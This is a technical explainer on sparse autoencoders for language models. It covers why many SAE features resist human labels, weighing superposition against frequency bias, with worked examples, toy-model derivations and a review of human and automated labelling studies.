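# Why many sparse autoencoder features resist human labels: superposition and frequency bias

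## Sparse autoencoder features and how people label them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a large language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a weighted sum of a few features from a list of thousands or more. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a model does by analyzing its internal parts. Researchers hope that each feature will match one concept a person can name, such as legal language or Arabic script. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes public collections of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. However, many SAE features, often including the most active ones, match no concept that anyone has managed to name, and researchers disagree about why.

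### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The" is a single token, while a rare word may be split into several. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called the token's activations.

In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Partway through the model, the vector at a given "the" holds information about the word and the text before it. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) did most of their work in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* on two small open models, Pythia-70M, where this vector has 512 numbers, and Pythia-410M, where it has 1,024.

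Reading such a vector one number at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small transformer that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. SAEs are an attempt to replace polysemantic neurons with monosemantic features, which each respond to one concept.

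### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a strength for every feature:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

W has one row of weights per feature, b has one bias per feature, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features that are still above zero:

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is the direction that one feature adds back, and c is a fixed offset. A feature (some papers say "latent") consists of an encoder row, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which determines what it contributes. There are usually many more features than entries in the vector. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, and focused mostly on one with 4,096.

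Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make a loss small, averaged over a very large number of tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) explains that ReLU without a penalty is not enough, because it removes negative values but leaves many small positive ones, and the network could reconstruct its input without separating it into distinct features. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Raising it leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

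To show the arithmetic with an invented example, suppose there are four features and the token "the" in "the integral converges" has the activation x = (2, 1). For brevity, let each encoder row equal the feature's decoder direction, as Cunningham and colleagues also did, and let c be zero.

| Feature | Direction | Direction · x | Bias | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | −0.7 | 1.3 |
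| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Features 1 and 3 fire. The decoder adds 1.3 × (1, 0) to 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (1.9, 0.8), which misses the true vector by 0.1 and 0.2. The squared error is 0.05. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, so the total loss is 0.28. Features 1 and 2 could have rebuilt the vector exactly, at strengths 2.0 and 1.0, but with a penalty of 0.30. The inexact reconstruction therefore has the lower loss.

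If feature 1 fires on every "the" and feature 3 fires throughout mathematical text, a person can read the two firing together as "the, in mathematics". But training doesn't select for features that can be read this way, because the loss contains an error term and a sparsity term, and neither depends on whether a person could name the features.

A common variant drops the penalty and instead fixes the number of active features at k. The encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, only feature 1 would survive in the example, and the squared error would rise to 1.49. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, keeps 64 of 2,048 features. SAEs for language models are often sparser. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines some with 16,384 features, of which roughly 10 to 20 are active at once.

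### How a person labels a feature

Training produces features without labels. To label a feature, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model and the SAE, records where the feature fires, and reads the passages where it fires most strongly, called its top-activating examples. The label is a short description of what these examples share. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two easy cases. A feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" gets the label "mathematics", and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" gets the label "typos". As with the typos, the examples can share a form that has nothing to do with their meaning.

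Bricken and colleagues turned this into a scoring procedure. An annotator, who did not know whether an item was a feature or a neuron, interpreted it using the text on which it fired and the next tokens it made more likely. The annotator then gave the interpretation up to 14 points, rating their confidence in it (0 to 3), how well the strongly activating tokens fit it (0 to 5), how well the predicted tokens fit it (0 to 3) and how specific it was (0 to 3). A partial mismatch in the predicted tokens could still earn one point if the mismatched tokens had clearly weaker effects.

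*Towards Monosemanticity* draws its examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if you read only the top examples. Even a good feature is less specific at weaker activations. One feature in the paper fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic accounts for 81% of the tokens that activate the feature, but the share ranges from 25% where the feature barely fires to 98% where it fires most strongly. A label written from the top examples would therefore be wrong for most of the tokens that barely activate the feature.

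### Automated interpretation

Kim and colleagues note that a typical SAE has 16,384 to 262,144 features, and that people usually inspect only around a hundred manually. Because reading examples for every feature by hand is impractical, most labels since 2023 have come from language models, through a procedure that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI devised for single neurons.

Automated labelling imitates how a person labels a feature. One language model, the explainer, receives passages on which the feature fires and writes a label. Another language model call, the scorer, receives only the label and new text, and predicts how strongly the feature will fire on each token. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Bricken and colleagues gave the explainer 49 examples: 10 from the top of the feature's activation range, 24 from lower in the range, 5 chosen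 at random, and 10 in which the tokens that activate the feature most strongly appeared in other contexts. The scorer then made 540 predictions per feature.

Cunningham and colleagues reported results for an unselected sample, the first five features in one of their dictionaries. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so predictions based on it were slightly worse than chance. All three labels sound sensible. Kim and colleagues point out that a low score doesn't identify the problem, since the feature may have no single pattern or the explainer may have missed the pattern.

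Prompts for explainer models tend to assume that each feature has a pattern to find. The prompt in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) includes the instruction to "isolate the single common thread that explains every activation", but it also provides a fixed reply for evidence that is too noisy or contradictory. That reply is the only accurate answer for a polysemantic feature, because no single thread explains all of its activations.

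Public databases store these labels. The best known, Neuronpedia, has a page for each feature with its top-activating tokens and automatic label. Studies such as *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) take their data directly from it.

### Two senses of "top activating"

The phrase "top activating" can describe passages or features, and the two are easy to confuse.

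To label a feature, people start by searching a large corpus for the K text spans on which it activates most strongly, a method Shu and colleagues call MaxAct. Every feature that ever fires has such top-activating spans, even one that fires on ten tokens in a billion.

Other work starts from the passages and searches for features. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which studies models with deliberately planted quirks, runs a set of prompts through an SAE and takes each feature's highest activation in each prompt. It then averages these values over the prompts and keeps at most the 150 features with the highest averages, so most features never appear on the final list.

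A researcher who picks features at random samples a different population from one who looks at the features that activate most strongly on a sentence. The complaint that the most active features lack labels can therefore be true even when the features in a random sample seem easy to label.

### Firing frequency, density and dominance

A feature's firing frequency is the fraction of tokens on which it is active, meaning its value is nonzero. Bricken and colleagues call this fraction the feature's density. By convention, a dense feature is active on more than about 10% of tokens. The "high density cluster" in *Towards Monosemanticity* centres on features that fire on about one token in 100,000 in the run used to illustrate it, so the name does not refer to dense features in this sense.

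Dominance measures share instead of frequency. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, divide a feature's activation on an input by the total activation of all features on that input:

ρᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) / (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

They then average over inputs. For example, an SAE with three features might process a text of 20 tokens. Feature A fires with strength 1 on every token. Feature B fires only on the last token, with strength 24. Feature C fires with strength 1 on each of the first 19 tokens.

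| Feature | Firing frequency | Average activation | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1.00 | 47.7% |
| B | 5% | 1.20 | 4.8% |
| C | 95% | 0.95 | 47.5% |

B has the largest average activation and by far the largest single value, so it would rank first by peak activation. But it matters on only one token, where it accounts for 96% of the total. A and C are dense and together make up nearly all of the representation on every other token. The "strongest" feature therefore depends on the ranking rule, and studies that use different rules do not always describe the same features.

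In real SAEs, too, a small share of the features supplies much of the activation. Zhang and Wang measured more than 600 SAEs and found that a median of 3.3% of the features supplied half of the total activation. The ten features that fired most often together supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input, in dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features. Features that fire on more than 90% of tokens typically make up only 0.02% to 0.04% of a dictionary, or between three and seven features in an SAE with 16,384.

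### Function words and Zipf's law

Word frequencies are similarly lopsided. The most common words in English are function words, grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "and" that hold sentences together and carry little meaning alone. A word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, a pattern made famous by the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. If the most common word makes up 6% of a text, the second makes up about 3%, the hundredth about 0.06% and the thousandth about 0.006%.

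An SAE's training data follows this curve, because every token supplies one activation vector. Bricken and colleagues trained on about 8 billion vectors. At 6%, "the" would account for some 480 million of them, compared with 480,000 for the word at rank 1,000. In one of their larger dictionaries, over a hundred features responded mainly to "the" in different contexts, and they had not expected such features. They also suspected that an SAE has more trouble finding rare features because the training data contains fewer examples of them.

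### Two explanations for missing labels

According to the superposition explanation, a language model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. The SAE separates those directions imperfectly, so many features pick up fragments of several concepts and no single label fits them.

According to the frequency bias explanation, the training objective gives common patterns the most weight because it sums errors over tokens. The SAE would therefore use much of its capacity, and especially its most active features, to represent the statistics of function words and other frequent tokens, which may not match any concept a person would name.

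## How many features people fail to label

In 2026 Kim and colleagues published an estimate of how many features in an entire SAE nobody can label. They built DECODE, a program that displays a feature's activating examples beside its automatic labels, and had three interpretability researchers use it to sort the SAE's 16,384 features. About half of the features ended up with good labels, and most of the others had no pattern that the process could identify. However, software made more than 99% of those decisions, and the researchers found no pattern in a much smaller share of the features they judged themselves.

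### Sorting features with DECODE

The SAE decomposes activations from layer 31 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, about three quarters of the way through the model. For each feature, DECODE shows 20 examples, five from each quarter of the feature's activating examples ranked by activation strength. It displays them beside labels written independently by three language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), the phrases those labels agree on, and three automated scores for each label.

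A researcher using DECODE works in three stages. In the first, the researcher compares pairs of features with similar decoder directions and marks a pair as "incoherent splitting" if the two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary, as when one fires on "state" and the other on the remaining words that begin with "sta". In the second, the researcher checks whether the labels of single features are right. A feature counts as "well-explained" only if its label fits all of its examples and separates them from text on which the feature doesn't fire.

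The third stage sorts the remaining features by what went wrong. If the examples share a surface pattern that the labels omit, such as a prefix, the category is "missed syntax". If they share a topic or tone that the labels omit, it is "missed context". In both cases the failure lies with the explainer, because a person can see the pattern. "Noisy activation" means that the examples have no coherent pattern, and Kim and colleagues attribute this failure to the SAE. It is the only one of the five categories in which a person looked for a pattern and found none.

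The three experts had between one and three years of research experience in interpretability, and each spent about two hours on the task, enough for fewer than 170 judgments. DECODE therefore trains a classifier on each expert's judgments and uses it to sort the remaining features. For single features, the classifier takes 11 summary numbers, which cover the automated scores, the agreement among the three labels and the activation statistics. The examples themselves are not part of its input. In each cell of the results below, the first number is the count by hand, and the number in parentheses is the total after the classifier has sorted the remaining features.

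| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | 41 (8,403) | 40 (7,567) | 61 (7,319) |
| Noisy activation | 16 (7,123) | 20 (7,369) | 25 (7,613) |
| Missed syntax | 3 (70) | 6 (1,187) | 4 (820) |
| Missed context | 2 (731) | 3 (243) | 2 (590) |
| Incoherent splitting | 26 (57) | 16 (18) | 14 (42) |
| Total | 88 (16,384) | 85 (16,384) | 106 (16,384) |

The well-explained share of the whole dictionary is 45% to 51%, depending on the expert, and the noisy share is 43% to 46%.

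### Hand labels and propagated labels

Of the features that the experts sorted by hand, only 18%, 24% and 24% are noisy. Part of the gap comes from the first stage, which searches for split pairs and so adds many of them to the hand-sorted sample. Without the split features, the noisy share by hand rises to 26%, 29% and 27%, while the share after propagation is still 44% to 47%.

The hand-sorted share is not a reliable estimate for the dictionary either, because DECODE doesn't choose features at random. It starts with typical members of different clusters, moves on to features near the classifier's decision boundary, and finishes with features on which several classifiers disagree. The experts therefore saw unusually many borderline cases. A random sample could contain more or fewer noisy features than theirs. One expert suggested that DECODE should also show a random sample of the features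 it had classified with confidence, which would help settle the question.

Kim and colleagues did check the labels against a reference set. It consists of the 233 features that at least one expert had put into a final category by hand. One of the authors and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled these features independently, and the author then chose the final labels with the model's reasons at hand. The measure of agreement is macro-F1. For each category, precision P is the share of features placed in the category that belong there, and recall R is the share of features belonging there that were found. The two combine into

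F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the average over the five categories, each with equal weight. The experts' hand labels scored 0.60, 0.65 and 0.63. The propagated labels scored 0.29, 0.23 and 0.25. Random guessing among five categories would score about 0.2 at best, so the classifier did little better than chance on these features.

The classifier may do better on ordinary features than on the reference set, which is full of difficult ones, but no measurement confirms this. On the reference set, each expert's complete labels (by hand and propagated) recovered 67% to 87% of the noisy features but only 55% to 75% of the well-explained ones. If the classifier makes similar mistakes elsewhere, the total of more than 7,000 noisy features is too high. Automated scores err in the opposite direction. When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with fixed score thresholds, the thresholds recovered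 10% of the noisy features and labeled 58% of them well-explained.

The experts also disagreed with each other. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Pairs of experts reached kappas of 0.48 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They differed mainly in strictness, as some experts accepted a label as good enough where others called the feature noisy. Any estimate of the share of unlabelled features depends on where experts draw that line. Only 33 features received a final hand label from more than one expert.

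The experts' hand labels give modest evidence that the models' labels are not to blame for most failures. Leaving split pairs aside, the experts judged 81 times that a feature had failed. In 61 of those judgments the reason was noise, and in the other 20 the expert saw a pattern that the labelling models had missed. The evidence is only modest because an expert who overlooks a pattern will also call the feature noisy, and the experts spent only about a minute on each judgment. For example, Expert 2 at first rejected the label "missing" for one feature because few examples seemed to match it, then accepted the label after looking more closely and noticing paraphrases such as "citation omitted".

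The noisy category also doesn't distinguish between the proposed causes. It would probably include both a polysemantic feature that fires on three unrelated concepts and a feature that fires on nothing in particular. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features may need their own category. The superposition explanation predicts many polysemantic features, so a count of noisy features does not test it until someone separates the two kinds.

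### The first human ratings

Older human ratings are more favourable. Adam Jermyn, a member of Bricken and colleagues' team, did their blind ratings of features and neurons from a one-layer model on the 14-point scale. The team divided the activation range of each feature or neuron into 11 equal intervals, and Jermyn scored each sampled interval separately, 412 in total from 162 features and neurons.

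The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis about what the neuron represented. The team considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8. These results established that SAE features are much easier to interpret than neurons, but they don't give the share of features that the rater could not label. A median of 12 shows only that at least half of the intervals scored 12 or higher, so a third of them could still have scored 0.

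The ratings also left out some of the features least likely to have labels. Of the 4,096 features in the dictionary, Bricken and colleagues excluded the 168 that never fired in 100 million examples and the 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million, about 11% in total.

Features are less specific at weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues suggested that this may be because a learned feature lies at a slight angle to the direction that would represent the concept properly. Such a feature would fire strongly on the right concept and weakly on other things, which fits the superposition explanation.

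They also shuffled the weights of their language model, which removed the concepts it had learned, and read the features of an SAE trained on the result. Many features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the team could name these. The others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and the team could not find interpretations that made much sense. The reading was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that people do not find a pattern in every feature they see.

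### The effect of very rare features

The share of features that people fail to label depends on which features are included. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on a different one-layer model from Anthropic's. About 60% of its features formed a separate cluster that fired on fewer than one in 10,000 tokens. Of the first eight features outside that cluster, six seemed interpretable. The post presents this as a casual check, and with only eight features, a 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share runs from about 35% to 97%.

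The features in the rare cluster did not seem interpretable. If the rate of six out of eight holds across the other 40% of the dictionary, then 30% of all features are interpretable. The unlabelled share of the same SAE is therefore 25% without the rare features and 70% with them.

These rare features also fit neither explanation well. Almost all of their encoder rows pointed in nearly the same direction, and on one input 95% of them fired together. Leaving them out reduced the share of the model's performance that the SAE preserved only from 92% to 91%. A reader suggested in a comment under the post that these features were dying. If a feature is useless for reconstruction, the sparsity penalty pushes it to fire as rarely as possible. Training would then select its direction to avoid activation in general, and the few tokens that still activated it need not share a meaning. Neither the post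 nor the comment tested this idea over the course of training. If it is right, some unlabelled features are by-products of training and have little to do with superposition or frequency bias.

### Sorting features into broad categories

Human agreement was higher in a study where experts only had to sort features into categories. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, investigated why language models infer connections between unrelated events. To find out what the features active in their tasks represented, they had two experts choose a category for each one, such as "character names", "negative behaviors" or "causal reasoning". The experts could choose "Uncategorized" if the evidence did not support any single interpretation.

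The two experts agreed on 84.2% of the features, with a kappa of 0.79, and a third expert settled the disagreements. By the formula above, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about a quarter of the features. But both experts saw GPT-4o's category suggestions before they decided, so some of their agreement may come from following the same suggestion.

Mai and colleagues do not state in their text how many features the experts sorted or what share remained uncategorized, so their study measures human consistency but does not give a failure rate. Their "structural" category, which covers features that track grammar, function words and sentence connectors, is still relevant to the frequency bias explanation. A feature that fires on "of" and "the" would go into this category and count as interpreted, but a researcher who hopes to find concepts such as deception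 or legal language might say that the same feature has no meaningful label.

### Labels that many features share

A feature's label can be accurate but not very informative. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. Experts had labelled them by hand for an earlier project on circuits, the chains of features through which a model computes an answer. The features had only 235 distinct labels. "Plural nouns" appeared 101 times, "plural animate nouns" 36 times and "promotes singular verbs" 25 times. Only 129 features, or 18%, had a label that no other feature shared.

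McCann also calculated how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to. Identifying one feature among N takes log₂N bits of information, which is 9.50 bits for 722 features. If nₐ features share the label a, a person who knows the label still needs log₂nₐ bits to pick out the right one. The average information in a label is therefore

I = log₂N − Σ (nₐ/N) log₂nₐ

where the sum runs over all distinct labels. A unique label leaves nothing to resolve, while "plural nouns" leaves 6.7 bits. On average the labels supplied 6.65 bits and left 2.85, which is equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

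The experts' notes include details that the short labels omit. According to the notes, some "plural nouns" features fire in algebra, others in scientific text and others in several languages. One note ends with "not sure if spurious". Notes were optional, and the experts wrote them for only 70 features, but 39 of the notes contain a qualification such as "mostly" or "except".

McCann argues that the usual automated scores cannot detect this problem, because "plural nouns" may predict the activations of all 101 features well. McCann proposes, but does not run, a test that compares each feature with its closest neighbours. A judge would receive the label and two texts, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and would use the label to tell which is which. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 50%.

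The 82% of features with shared labels should not be counted as unlabelled, because two features in different layers may both respond to plural nouns, and the label is then correct for both. The corpus is also far from a random sample. Many of its most common labels concern grammatical number, and McCann attributes the heavier sharing in Gemma largely to the number of annotated features from one conceptual area. There is also a small discrepancy in the counts. The two models contributed 470 and 277 features, and removing the one duplicate that McCann mentions leaves 746, not 722. Since the analysis covers only features that received a label, it can't show how many features cannot be labelled. It does show that many labelled features would fail a stricter standard than having a label.

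### Why the shares differ

Some of the variation comes from different rules for what counts as a successful label. Suppose a feature fires on legal terms in 16 of its 20 examples and on unrelated text in the other four. In DECODE, this feature is not well-explained because the label has to fit every example. Mai and colleagues instruct experts to choose the dominant interpretation, so the feature gets a category. On Bricken and colleagues' scale, it might lose a few points for consistency and still score above 8. The three methods could therefore produce different failure rates for the same features.

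Whether people can label a feature also depends on how much effort they put into it. Bricken and colleagues found three features that fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. One fired more on letters and another more on digits. The third had no obvious rule, and someone who studied it for only a minute could easily have called it noisy. The team eventually decoded the strings and found that it fired on those containing ordinary text.

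A larger dictionary can have more specific features and still be harder to label, because each label has to describe a narrower condition. A dictionary with 512 features for the same language model had a single base64 feature, which fired on all base64 strings and was simple to name. The dictionary with 4,096 features had the three narrower base64 features, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Small dictionaries also had features that fired on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. Larger dictionaries instead had features for the same token in particular contexts.

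Results may also differ by layer. Mai and colleagues chose late-middle layers because they expected earlier layers to represent mostly words and syntax and the final layers to specialize in predicting the next token. The DECODE results come from one late-middle layer, and Kim and colleagues caution that other layers, model families and dictionary sizes may give different results.

The largest difference may come from sampling random features instead of the strongest ones. If about 3% of the features supply half of the total activation, as in the median SAE that Zhang and Wang measured, a random sample of 100 features would contain about three of them. If a person could label all the features except those three, the unlabelled share would be 3%, even though half of the activation would come from features without labels. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Bricken and colleagues report a separate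 human failure rate for the strongest features. Automated scores are easier to break down by dominance, but a low score doesn't always mean that people can't label a feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) includes low-scoring features that people can usually interpret.

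## What superposition theory predicts about features

Researchers can test the superposition explanation by checking its predictions, most of which come from small networks in which the researchers choose the concepts themselves. Counting unlabelled features is not enough, because the count does not show why the features lack labels.

### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to compress a long list of numbers into a shorter one and then restore it. Each number xᵢ in the list x is the strength of one concept (the paper calls concepts "features"). Most of the time a concept is absent and xᵢ is 0. When it is present, its strength is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The network turns the n strengths into a vector h = Wx with d entries, where d is smaller than n, and reconstructs the list as

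x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

This W belongs to the toy network and is not the encoder of an SAE. Its column Wᵢ is the direction in which the network stores concept i, and multiplying by Wᵀ reads each concept back along its own direction. The bias b shifts each reading by a constant. Training minimizes the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of concept i. In a language model, importance would correspond to how much a concept helps to predict text. It is separate from frequency, since a concept can be rare and important, or frequent and of little use.

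With fewer dimensions than concepts, the network can either drop some concepts or store them in directions that overlap.

### Two concepts in one dimension

The smallest case has two concepts and only one dimension to represent them. Concept 1 has importance 1 and is present with probability p₁. Concept 2 has importance I, which is at most 1, and is present with probability p₂. The concepts occur independently, and the model has no bias term.

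Suppose the network gives the dimension to concept 1, so that W = (1, 0). It then restores concept 1 perfectly and always outputs zero for concept 2. The squared error is x₂², which averages 1/3 when concept 2 is present, so

loss from dropping concept 2 = I·p₂/3

The network can instead store the two concepts in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). The single stored number is h = x₁ − x₂, and the two readings are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

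| Concepts present | h | Reading of concept 1 | Reading of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1, at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only 2, at 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 at 0.8 and 2 at 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The readings are exact unless both concepts are present. If they are, each reading is too low by the smaller of the two strengths (0.3 in the table). The square of the smaller of two independent values between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. Both concepts are present with probability p₁p₂, and the two errors have weights 1 and I, so

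loss from sharing = p₁p₂(1 + I)/6

Sharing has the lower loss when p₁p₂(1 + I)/6 < I·p₂/3, which simplifies to

p₁ < 2I/(1 + I)

If concept 2 is a tenth as important as concept 1, the threshold is 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. Concept 1 gets the dimension to itself if it is present more often than that, and otherwise shares it. If concept 2 is a hundredth as important, the threshold falls to about 2%. If the two are equally important, the threshold is 100%, so they share the dimension unless concept 1 is always present. The frequency of concept 2 cancels out, because both losses occur only when concept 2 is present.

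Sharing a dimension depends on the ReLU. Without it, concept 1 at 0.8 would give concept 2 a reading of −0.8, and the network would make an error whenever either concept was present. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains from storing more concepts than it has dimensions. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the ReLU helps when concepts are either fully on or off. The best linear reading explains half of each concept's variance, however rare the concepts are. With a ReLU, the share explained is 1 − p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that each concept is present. If each is present 1% of the time, that is about 99%.

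The exact threshold depends on the assumptions. For on/off concepts it is half as high, I/(1 + I), because colliding concepts are then always at full strength. The derivation also compares only two arrangements. In a comment published with the toy model paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-concept case for all weights. He found a third arrangement, in which two frequent and important concepts point the same way, each with a weight of about 0.71, so the network cannot distinguish them.

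Sharing also degrades the rarer concept more, because the other concept is present more often to interfere with it. Concept 1 loses p₁p₂/6 when it shares, compared with p₁/3 if the network dropped it, so it loses a fraction p₂/2 of its signal. Concept 2 loses a fraction p₁/2. For example, if concept 1 is the word "the", present on 6% of tokens, and concept 2 is a legal citation, present on 0.1%, then "the" loses 0.05% of its signal and the citation loses 3%.

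### Interference among many concepts

In a larger network, one concept's direction can overlap with many others. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 20 concepts and five dimensions, where each concept was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the concepts were always present, the network gave each of the five most important its own dimension and dropped the rest. As the concepts became rarer, the network began to store the less important ones in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. When they were very rare, every concept shared its dimensions with others.

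In two dimensions, the directions for five equally important concepts, each present 5% of the time, form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a concept at full strength gives each neighbour a false reading of cos 72°, or 0.31. The other two concepts get readings of −0.81, which the ReLU sets to zero. If only one concept is present, a reading of 0.9 must therefore come from the right concept, but a reading of 0.2 could also come from a neighbour at strength 0.65. A bias of −0.31 would remove the false readings, but it would also erase the right concept whenever its strength was below 0.31. Training produced a compromise between these errors, with a slightly negative bias and somewhat longer directions.

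How often each concept occurs affects how the network arranges their directions. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five concepts more frequent, the other four directions moved away from that concept's direction. When they made it about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped storing it and arranged the other four directions as two opposite pairs.

Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. They expect superposition to occur there, but are much less sure about the geometric shapes. Their indirect evidence is that real networks, like one of their toy models, often have both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons in the same layer.

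### How many concepts a layer can hold

The number of concepts that a layer can hold depends on how many are present at once and how the next layer reads them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the direction aⱼ that stores concept j from the direction bᵢ that reads concept i. If concept j has strength zⱼ, the reading of concept i is

ẑᵢ = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ)

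where the sum runs over all the other concepts and is the interference. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are enough to keep every reading within ε of the truth, for any combination of at most k concepts with strengths between −1 and 1.

Random directions give one answer. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k concepts together cause an error of at most ε. In d dimensions, the probability that two random directions overlap by more than a given amount falls exponentially with d. It follows that a number of dimensions proportional to

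k² log n / ε²

is enough for n concepts. For a fixed k, the number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no other choice of directions does much better. The overlaps bᵢ · aⱼ form a matrix of rank at most d. A matrix with values near 1 on the diagonal and tiny values elsewhere must have a high rank, so if d is too small, every large group of concepts contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Counting these pairs shows that some reading direction has at least 2k interfering concepts, and at least k of them shift its reading the same way. An input with these k concepts raises the error above ε. The number of dimensions must therefore be at least on the order of k² log(n/k)/log k.

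A more elaborate method of reading concepts from activations needs fewer dimensions. One such method, from compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements), searches for the set of concepts with the smallest total strength that would produce the observed activations. With suitable directions, about k log(n/k) dimensions are enough for exact recovery when k of n concepts are active.

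A simple reader can also manage with fewer dimensions if it may fail on a few inputs. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers a fixed set of k concepts with random directions, instead of every possible combination. Interference from different concepts then partly cancels out. Without noise, the probability that any reading is off by more than ε is at most δ if

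d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

For example, suppose 20 of 100,000 concepts are present, the error tolerance is 0.5, and the failure probability is 1%. Vompa's formula requires about 2,700 dimensions. Garg and colleagues' random-direction construction would need about 88,000 because it has to work for every combination of concepts.

These guarantees depend heavily on how many concepts are present at once. With 4,096 dimensions and the same tolerances, Vompa's formula covers about 660 million concepts if 20 are present, but only about 1,800 if 40 are. Orthogonal directions alone could represent 4,096 concepts, so the formula gives a sufficient condition, not a true limit. In simulations with up to 24 concepts present, a more precise approximation closely matched the observed failure rates when failures were rare.

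The exponential growth also requires new concepts to be rarer than the old ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that if every concept is present with the same fixed probability, adding concepts also raises k, and the number that fits grows only in proportion to d. Language may meet this requirement because many of its concepts are very rare. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with a modest public presence, who probably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens.

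Real concepts don't have random directions. Vompa mentions "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions. This overlap makes both concepts easier to read in an ordinary sentence about the holidays, but makes Christmas in July harder to represent.

### From polysemantic neurons to unlabelled features

These results explain why neurons are hard to label. A layer that represents more concepts than it has neurons can't have a separate neuron for each one, so most neurons respond to several. Neurons can also respond to several concepts for other reasons. Shi and colleagues give the example of two concepts whose directions are perpendicular but rotated 45° from the neuron axes, so that both neurons respond to both concepts even though the directions don't overlap. They also review work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons formed by chance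 in networks with enough neurons for every concept.

The same explanation doesn't transfer to SAE features, because an SAE is designed to undo superposition. It has more features than the layer has dimensions, so it can give each concept its own feature even if the concepts' directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues proposed this as one of three ways to deal with superposition, along with training models without it and combining the two approaches. If an SAE found every concept and read it accurately, all its features would be monosemantic, no matter how many concepts the model stored. Superposition can therefore explain unlabelled features only if the SAE fails to recover the concepts.

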